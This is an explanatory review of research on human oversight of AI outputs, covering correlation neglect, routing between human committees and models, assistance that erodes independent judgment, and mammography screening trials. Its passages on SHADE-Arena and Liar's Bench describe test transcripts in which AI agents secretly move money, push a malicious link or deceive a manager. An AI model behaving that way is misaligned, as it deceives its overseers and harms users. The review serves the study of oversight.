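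If the AI had reached its verdict from separate evidence, the same reasoning would have been correct and raised the reviewer's accuracy to 82.6%. Treating two opinions as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence is a mistake called correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use correlation neglect to explain when assistance helps. They split the effect of seeing the AI's answer into two parts:

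gain from assistance = added information − behavioral penalty.

The added information is what a person would gain from the AI's answer by using it perfectly. The behavioral penalty is how far the person's actual gain falls short of that. If the penalty is larger than the added information, the person does worse with the AI's answer than without it, even though the answer is informative.

To work out both parts, they assume that the human and the AI each estimate a number from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. Let b be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the human's clues and a that of the AI's. If the human treats the AI's clues as entirely new, the expected squared error is

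1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a.

The first term is the error the human would have if none of the clues overlapped. The second is the error the overlap adds. For comparison, the human alone has an error of 1/(b + h), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(b + a).

When b = 1, h = 1 and the overlap is 0.67, the human alone has an error of 0.5. An AI with half the human's precision (a = 0.5) adds information that lowers the error by 0.017, but the penalty raises it by 0.024, so the assisted human's error is 0.507. If the AI's precision equals the human's, the added information lowers the error by 0.045 and the penalty raises it by 0.027. The assisted human's error is then 0.482, which is lower than either the human's or the AI's alone.

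What happens as the AI improves depends on the overlap. Amin and colleagues identify three regimes, shown here for b = h = 1, with the AI's precision as a multiple of the human's:

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Assisted human is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

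In the low regime, where the overlap is below one half, most of what the AI tells the human is new, so even a weak AI helps. In the intermediate regime, a weak AI hurts, and assistance is worthwhile only within a fairly narrow range. In the high regime, which begins at an overlap of 0.75 in this example, the assisted human never outperforms both the AI and the unassisted human.

By the model's formula, double-counting can raise the human's squared error by at most one eighth compared with working alone. Keeping an assisted human in charge can do more harm than this when the AI alone would be much more accurate.

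An AI can improve without its clues overlapping less with the human's. If it improves by drawing more clues at random from the same sources, the human will already have about the same share of them. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually do best if people keep neglecting the overlap. If people allowed for it correctly, the assisted human would never do worse than the human or the AI alone. The model also makes the generous assumption that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are.

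Real overseers may make several mistakes at once. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own information. The researchers concluded that unless people can correct these mistakes, cases should usually go to a human alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

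The two mistakes can partly cancel. If the reviewer in the earlier example gave the AI's verdict half its proper weight, the odds for the report and the AI together would be about 3.6 to 1, so the reviewer would still believe the test and be right 80% of the time. But giving too little weight to an AI that does have new information wastes part of its value.

It is also uncertain how well this kind of model describes people in general. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with faces, two rules that don't follow Bayes' theorem fitted people's revisions better than the model Agarwal and colleagues used for the radiologists.

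### Ignoring good advice

In the example with an AI at 90% and a human at 80%, rejecting good advice can cost more than accepting bad advice. The human can gain up to 18 points by adopting the AI's verdict where only the AI is right, and can lose at most 8 by adopting it where only the human is right:

final accuracy = 80% + 18% × (share of good advice accepted) − 8% × (share of bad advice accepted).

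| Reviewer | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Wary | 40% | 10% | 86.4% |
| Trusting | 90% | 60% | 91.4% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The wary reviewer accepts bad advice far less often than the trusting one but makes more errors overall. The wary reviewer could be the better choice if the AI were less accurate or its errors were especially dangerous.

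Doctors lost accuracy this way in the kidney trial described earlier, where they took up fewer than half of GPT-5's useful corrections.

People who are better at resisting incorrect AI advice may not be better at using correct advice. *What Is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice less often (3.9% against 9.0%), but they were no more willing to follow correct advice.

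Telling people to trust AI more, or less, tends to move their acceptance of correct and incorrect advice in the same direction. To accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice, they need to recognize which advice is wrong. According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the main weakness of AI advice is that people can't distinguish accurate from inaccurate advice well enough, so they reject too much that is accurate and accept too much that is not.

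### When does a dependent opinion still count?

Philosophers have debated whether someone who defers to another person adds any evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered a layperson who learns that many people share an expert's view. He argued that if those people would accept whatever the expert says, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the expert's own view, however many of them there are.

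Goldman's argument gives a way to measure how much evidence an overseer's endorsement provides that the AI is right. The measure is the rate at which the overseer endorses the AI's correct verdicts, divided by the rate at which they endorse its wrong ones. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the endorsement carries no information.

| Overseer | Endorses right verdicts | Endorses wrong verdicts | Ratio |
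|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 80% accurate | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Same person, copying half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.2 |
| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.6 |

The last two rows cover only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot. A rough calculation gives a similar result for Anthropic's permission requests. If the testers approved harmless commands 97% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users approve requests overall, the ratio is 97/86.4, or about 1.1.

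Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people can rely on someone else's judgment and still exercise their own. They may have good reasons for trusting the source, watch for signs that it is mistaken, and be ready to change their minds. Their agreement is then some evidence that the source is right, unlike that of a follower who accepts everything the source says.

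Goldman's condition allows for such a person, because someone who would notice some of the expert's mistakes has a ratio above 1. The harder case is a reviewer who trusts the AI only because of its good record and can't detect errors in individual verdicts. That trust is informative to someone who doesn't know the record, but a team that has measured the AI's accuracy learns nothing from it about the item at hand.

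David Estlund argued in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that deferring to a leader can make individual voters more accurate, and that under some conditions it does so without making their votes statistically dependent, so the group can benefit too. In the copying model, deferring to the AI does raise the human's accuracy, from 80% to 85%. But the model doesn't meet Estlund's conditions for independence, because the human copies the AI's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

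Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) showed that whether opinions are independent depends on which of their shared causes are held fixed. Two people who never speak can still have dependent opinions because they saw the same evidence. But they may interpret that evidence independently, in which case a second reader can catch the first reader's mistake, though not correct evidence that misleads everyone.

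The practical test of an overseer is whether they would have dissented had the AI been wrong, which their rate of agreement doesn't show. Suppose a reviewer accepts 99% of the AI's verdicts and objects to the other 1%, always correctly. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this reviewer misses nine out of ten of its errors and is only 1.1 times as likely to endorse a correct verdict as an incorrect one. Yet acting on the reviewer's objections raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. Another reviewer, who copies the AI's verdict half the time, objects to 13% of verdicts and has a higher ratio, 1.5, but only 4 of every 13 objections are right. Acting on all of them would lower accuracy to 85%.

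## What happens when people and models jointly judge AI outputs?

Three studies tested human-AI pairs on oversight tasks, such as checking the facts in a chatbot's answer or deciding whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously. Rishub Jain was joint first author of the first, done at Google DeepMind, and led the other two, which adapted its methods to more varied tasks. Pairing clearly reduced errors in the first study but barely did so in the other two.

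### Routing on a fact-checking task

Jain and colleagues' AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that they had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotes as evidence and give a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of their 1,918 sentences. The 475 online workers who checked the same sentences without AI help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

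Routing the sentences the AI was unsure about to the human majority raised accuracy to 89.3%. People decided only 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. The overall gain of 1.6 points matches the routing formula (14.6% × 10.8 points).

Judging by the totals, the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the human majority on about 82%. The AI's accuracy was therefore 32 points lower on the sentences it was unsure about than on those it was sure about, while the humans' accuracy was only 11 points lower. This is how the humans could be less accurate overall but more accurate on the sentences they received.

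Part of the gain came from pooling several people's verdicts. In a later round, a single unassisted rater was right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Sending those sentences to one such person would have given about 88.7% accuracy overall, one percentage point higher than the AI.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the same 280 sentences, even though it had been less accurate than people on those sentences. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The table compares individual accuracy for three of the groups.

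| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row, not reported directly. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and much worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right but did no worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Evidence was the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall.

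A likely reason is that an AI can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it might find a page with the correct date of a treaty but think the page is about a different treaty. Its verdict would mislead a reviewer, but the quote could still lead them to the right answer. Selecting the quotes seems to matter too, because people who saw only the raw search results were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as those who saw nothing.

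Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem with showing them the AI's verdicts. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who worked alone.

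To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence-only experiment with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, 3.6 percentage points above the AI alone.

### How much of the 91.3% would last?

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% confidence threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to report accuracy. The threshold therefore partly fits those particular sentences and would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The problem looks limited, because a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. A later round of human ratings also produced a gain at the same threshold, but this was only a partial test because it reused the same sentences and AI verdicts.

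A bigger problem is that practice may explain some of the two-point difference between 89.3% without evidence and 91.3% with it. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, and the 91.3% from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before.

The third wave of experiments, with about 471 people in each, supports this suspicion. Individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. With these more experienced people, evidence made almost no difference:

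| Who judged the AI's 280 unsure sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Unassisted majority | 90.3% |
| Majority with evidence | 90.5% |
| Majority with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing people everything had become harmful even on average. It lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The gain from routing is therefore better established than the gain from evidence, because routing helped both inexperienced and experienced raters. The best support for evidence-only assistance is the ten-group experiment, in which the group given only evidence scored 73.3% and the comparison group, tested at the same time and under the same conditions, scored 67.3%. That difference had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Evidence may help people who are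 new to a task and become unnecessary as they learn to find it themselves.

### A wider range of questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing on questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents, puzzles and deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. Three to five of the study's 420 online workers answered each question without seeing the model's output. They could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely only on AI, so some of the answers labeled "unassisted" may not have been fully independent.

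The researchers collected 1,886 questions but excluded one dataset on which the model was right 98% of the time, leaving 1,586. They used 40% of these to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to measure accuracy, which avoided the first study's problem of choosing and testing a threshold on the same items.

GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%. The four cells show how much more was possible:

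| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human majority right** | 390 (41.0%) | 85 (8.9%) |
| **Human majority wrong** | 266 (27.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

An oracle would have scored 77.8%. Human and AI errors overlapped only modestly, with a phi of about 0.28, but the humans were so much less accurate that they could correct the AI on just 85 questions. The router sent nine of these to humans but had a net gain of only four, so it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones. The researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

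The model's confidence was a poor guide to where humans could help. After calibration, it averaged 81% on questions that both got right, 77% where only the AI was right, 65% where only the humans were right and 52% where both were wrong. Sending humans only the questions below a low confidence threshold would therefore mostly give them questions they also get wrong, which takes time and corrects nothing on those questions. A higher threshold would send them more of the 85 questions that only they got right, but also more of the 266 where they would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Even the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight, would have given only 69.5% accuracy.

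Confidence was least useful on the three deception datasets, where its AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Recalibration cannot fix this. Yet these datasets, which made up a fifth of the test, contained a third of the questions that only the humans got right.

The largest opportunity was in SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does a routine job, such as managing email, and may also be pursuing a hidden harmful goal. The humans were right on 42% of the test transcripts and the model on 58%, but an oracle would have scored 80%. An opportunity can be large even when neither judge has much skill, because two unreliable judges often disagree. If two judges answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would be the only one right on 25% of them, and an oracle would score 75%.

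The answer key adds to the uncertainty because it labeled a transcript deceptive only if the agent succeeded at its hidden task. A judge who noticed a failed sabotage attempt and called the agent suspicious would be marked wrong, even though an overseer should want to know about the attempt.

### Offering two answers or splitting up the task

The researchers also tried assisting people on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. In one experiment, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

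People improved mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, where their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

A correct suggestion can make an answer easier to check. For example, someone answering a question about a long story can look for the passage that supports the suggested answer instead of remembering everything. But on tedious questions, such as working out a long logical expression, people seem to have accepted wrong suggestions to avoid doing the work. They also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

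The researchers describe this as overreliance. It was milder than in the fact-checking study because wrong suggestions did not make people less accurate than they were alone, although they did not help people correct the AI either. With majority votes, an oracle choosing between humans and AI was slightly less accurate when people saw the two suggestions (51.6%) than when they did not (53.3%).

In another experiment, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. It gave people the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the answers into a final one. The results, based on the majority of the final answers, varied greatly between datasets:

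| Dataset | Questions | Humans alone | AI alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

Splitting questions into subtasks worked well for those that need several facts, because people could look up each fact separately. On long stories, the model gave people almost none of the subtasks and the result equaled the model's score alone, so the improvement was not really due to human judgment. On GPQA Diamond, the model sometimes answered every subtask confidently and wrongly, and no later step caught the mistake.

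On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini split the work into subtasks that did not check for deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model's ten subtasks covered weeds, plants and keeping cats away, but not whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and all 14 subtasks concerned details such as spreadsheet columns. The model answered all 14 itself, so people had no chance to notice the transfer.

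These comparisons involve very few questions, and there was no benefit across all 122 test questions. The majority was right 29.5% of the time with subtasks, compared with 35.2% for humans working alone.

### Safety-relevant tasks

Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. The workers judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Each item received three ratings without assistance and three with each of two kinds of assistance. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the human committee's verdict.

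The researchers reviewed more than 40 datasets, looking for ones on which a model scored below 70%, because they needed enough errors to study who corrects them. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often current models make mistakes in ordinary oversight work.

Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. An oracle that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%.

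Pairing a human committee with a model also offered more than pairing the study's two models, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. The two models' errors overlapped more with each other (a phi of 0.60) than with human errors (0.41). On the test items, an oracle choosing between human and model judgments would have scored 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for an oracle choosing between the two models' judgments. Humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

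Some of the disagreements followed clear patterns. In one set of transcripts, an AI trading agent received inside information and then reported to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that the committees judged correctly, while the committees wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet judged correctly. They disagreed on four deceptive reports, and Sonnet was right about all of them. Following the committees in these disagreements would have reduced false alarms but missed some real deception.

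A pattern in which side wins disagreements can also reflect a quirk of the test. CulturalBench asks judges to mark each of several statements about a culture as true or false. The committees won 96 disagreements and lost 23 when Sonnet marked more than one statement true, but won only 20 and lost 133 when it marked exactly one true. A router could use this pattern, but nearly all the questions had exactly one true statement, so telling Sonnet that might have removed many of the same errors without human help.

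### Assistance that removed useful disagreement

For the first kind of assistance, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people would not just pick the answer with the highest confidence. For the second, Gemini divided the task into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the others blank. Gemini also had to state the overall goal and explain why each subtask mattered, so that it would not lose track of the question as GPT-5-mini had.

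The table shows how often the human committees were right, split by whether the corresponding model had answered the same item correctly by itself. The first column of percentages and the opportunities with assistance are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and assistance | Model right | Model wrong | All items | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no assistance | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 12.7% |
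| Sonnet, three candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini, no assistance | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini, subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% | 8.0% |

Humans' overall accuracy hardly changed, but the opportunity to correct the models fell by about 40%. On household tasks that spelled out an unsafe plan, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

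These are observational comparisons, so they don't prove that assistance caused the changes. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of random assignment. On the household-robot dataset, only 11 people provided all the unassisted ratings, while 43 provided the ratings with subtasks. Differences between these groups could account for part of the result. But a less capable group would normally do worse whether the model was right or wrong. The assisted committees did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as we would expect if they were following the model.

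Small differences in how researchers collect answers can distort such comparisons too. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues first had about seven ratings per question without assistance but only three with it. The larger committees voted more accurately, which made assistance look worse. On CulturalBench, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted ratings because of how they were formatted, which made subtasks look better. They corrected both problems before reporting the results above.

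Showing people several candidate answers from Sonnet did little to help them reject a wrong one. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, few of the people who chose a listed answer chose the right one: 11% on the deception dataset Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, which asks which reply a user preferred. In one Liar's Bench example, a trading agent openly told its manager about a tip it had received. All three unassisted people correctly judged the message not deceptive. All three people who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, though with less confidence than the unassisted group.

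The subtasks often left people with little to judge. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. In an example from Attune, the first subtask was to decide which reply showed more empathy. Gemini had filled in "Option B", and it later gave Option B as the better reply overall. All three people who saw these answers agreed with them, while all three unassisted people had correctly chosen Option A. The steps made the decision look more thorough, but each one repeated the model's choice.

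Sonnet and Gemini also couldn't search the web when they helped people, though they could when they answered the factual questions alone. This probably contributed to a 26-point fall in human accuracy on the FACTS dataset when people saw Sonnet's candidate answers. A team that measures an AI's accuracy with search therefore learns little about how good its advice will be without it.

### Why did routing miss most of the opportunity?

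Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, human-model pairings, confidence measures and ways of calibrating them. For each, they picked the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with this advantage, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source, human or AI.

This comparison is demanding because the better source can change from one dataset to the next, and a team may not know which it will be. Across all 3,163 test items, the best rule for routing between unassisted committees and Sonnet scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for the committees alone. Routing therefore gained only about one point over Sonnet, of the 12 that an oracle would have gained.

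One reason is that a model can make the same mistake every time. The researchers often measured a model's confidence by asking it the same question five times and counting how many answers agreed. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that the human committees got right, so its measured confidence was 100%. Even when all three humans agreed, they could only tie with Sonnet, and the rule kept the AI's answer in a tie.

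Training the rule on past results did not reliably help. With Gemini, one trained rule always chose the AI and missed all 418 items on which only the humans were right. A simpler rule that followed whichever side was more consistent got 86 of them right, but also replaced nearly 60 correct AI answers. The researchers also tried reading confidence from the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. No version consistently beat both the humans and the model.

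Another approach was to use the subject of each question to decide whether a human or the AI should judge it. The earlier multi-domain study had found that humans seemed better at spotting social manipulation, such as an AI coaxing a user for someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote these and similar patterns into instructions for a language model that assigned each item to a judge. Across the eight datasets, following its choices was on average 1.1 points less accurate than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns, which came from a few dozen disagreements, did not carry over to the new tasks.

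### Why the fact-checking study did better

The table compares routing to unassisted human majorities or committees. The last column uses Sonnet and only the test items, so its figures differ slightly from those for the full dataset.

| | Jain and colleagues | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| Humans | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
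| AI | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Gain over the better member | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | about 1 point |

The fact-checking AI's confidence tracked its errors well. It was right about 92% of the time when its confidence was above the threshold and 60.5% of the time when it was below, so a simple rule could find a small group of sentences with many mistakes. In the later studies, the models had high confidence in many of the errors that humans could correct, especially in deception tasks.

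Human accuracy also held up better on the sentences where the fact-checking AI had low confidence. People were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. In the multi-domain study, accuracy was low for both on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, at 37.7% for the model and 35.2% for the human majority. The AI's lead had shrunk from 19 points to about 2.5, but sending all those questions to humans would still have made the results slightly worse.

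Fact-checkers could also look for evidence independent of the AI's judgment. Answering factual questions with web search was among the few tasks where routing worked in the later studies. On FACTS Search, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% with GPT-5-mini alone to 88.3%. On the FACTS questions in Shi and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy from 81.2% with Sonnet alone to 86.2%, half of the possible gain. The benefit almost disappeared with Gemini, which scored 89.2% alone and so left fewer mistakes for people to catch.

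The form of the question also made the first study easier. Every sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was right. Unassisted individuals were right on 61.5% of the sentences that the AI was unsure about and got wrong, while guessing would have given 50%. Many questions in the multi-domain study had several options or required a written answer, so people could suspect that GPT-5-mini was wrong and still not know the correct answer. On the questions where it was least confident and wrong, individuals were right only 19.3% of the time. An overseer who only has to flag suspicious answers for review would not need to know the right ones, but these studies did not score flagging.

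## Which ways of working together keep the second judgment useful?

In the oversight studies, showing people an AI's answers removed many of the disagreements through which they could have corrected it. A team can preserve those disagreements by controlling what the human sees before judging, but someone then has to settle them. Four common arrangements differ on both points:

| Arrangement | What the human has seen when first judging | Who settles a disagreement |
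|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then revise | Nothing from the AI | The same human |
| Separate readings with arbitration | Nothing from the AI, or only part of its output | Other people, who see both verdicts |
| AI critic | A list of possible errors | The human reviewer |
| AI debate | An AI's case for each answer | The human judge |

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

When a reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, the team gets a judgment that the AI has not influenced. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

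Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three approaches cognitive forcing because they are designed to make people think before accepting advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The first column of percentages can be calculated from the other two.

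| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's suggestion. But it also seems to have made them a little less likely to use correct suggestions, which were three times as common as wrong ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

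The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants found these designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

In a later experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved reasoning puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where their answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. Someone who would switch half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about a quarter of the time at 5.

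The puzzle result is more encouraging than the experiment with photographs of faces, in which people changed their answers most when the AI contradicted one they had been nearly certain of. If people hold to their confident objections, the team keeps the objections most likely to be right, provided that confidence tracks accuracy. But the puzzle result comes from a small analysis that the researchers had not planned.

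The doctors in the kidney trial also answered first, though perhaps with less effort because they expected help. They then accepted fewer than half of GPT-5's useful corrections. Answering first protects the human's judgment but doesn't ensure that the human will use the AI's judgment well.

A team can check this by looking only at items where the first answers differed. One measure in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made predictions and then saw advice from several AIs, is the share of these items where the final answer is right. For the pair to beat the AI, this share must be higher than the AI's own accuracy on the same items, which was 69% in the earlier example of independent judges at 90% and 80%.

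If a team doesn't record people's first answers, it can only estimate how they respond to advice by comparing them with a separate group that received none, as Berger and colleagues had to do for some of their data. They propose skipping the revision and combining the two judgments with a rule (hybridisation), so that the gain depends on how good the rule is instead of on the reviewer's willingness to change their mind.

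### Breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested case of people and AI sharing this kind of work outside the laboratory. In standard European practice, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to an AI-supported procedure.

As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe it, the AI-supported procedure worked as follows:

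1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total, went to two radiologists and the rest to one.
2. The radiologist could see the risk score from the start.
3. The radiologist read the images without any marks from the AI.
4. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
5. Where there was a second radiologist, that person could see the first one's verdict.

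Radiologists could send difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together. They also had instructions to call back any woman in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-supported procedure detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for double reading. The table combines these results with those from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The numbers of false alarms and of cancers found between screenings are calculated from the published figures.

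| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with almost no extra false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

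Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, so most of the 76 extra ones would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some lives, but some of these cancers may never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

The trial is strong evidence that the whole procedure works better than double reading. It can't show how much of the gain came from hiding the marks during the first look, because in the AI-supported group the AI also chose which examinations got a second reader, its score was visible throughout, and radiologists had a special rule for the riskiest cases. To isolate the effect of an independent first look, researchers would need a randomized trial in which the groups differ only in when the marks appear.

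The first look was also only partly independent, because a radiologist who sees the AI's score has reason to search harder at a 10 and relax at a 2. The trial doesn't establish that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, since no group relied on the AI alone.

AI seems able to help even when people see its output while making their own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, in which software flagged possible growths while the doctor was looking. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the review also cites a study in which doctors' detection rate *without* AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. That study only compared two periods, so something other than AI may explain the decline. If AI did cause it, constant assistance weakened the judgment that a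 team would want as a check.

### An alert after the human's verdict

A German study withheld the AI's alerts until the radiologist had made a judgment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and each could choose to use viewing software with AI support. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see those tags before reading. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had rated it among the most suspicious, the software then showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

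In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 women returning for tests, of whom 204 were diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal to a group discussion, which led to 1,905 women returning for tests, of whom 20 had cancer. The AI and the radiologists therefore each caught some cancers the other had missed, but more than one in three women called back after an AI alert had cancer, compared with about one in 95 of those called back after radiologists questioned a normal tag.

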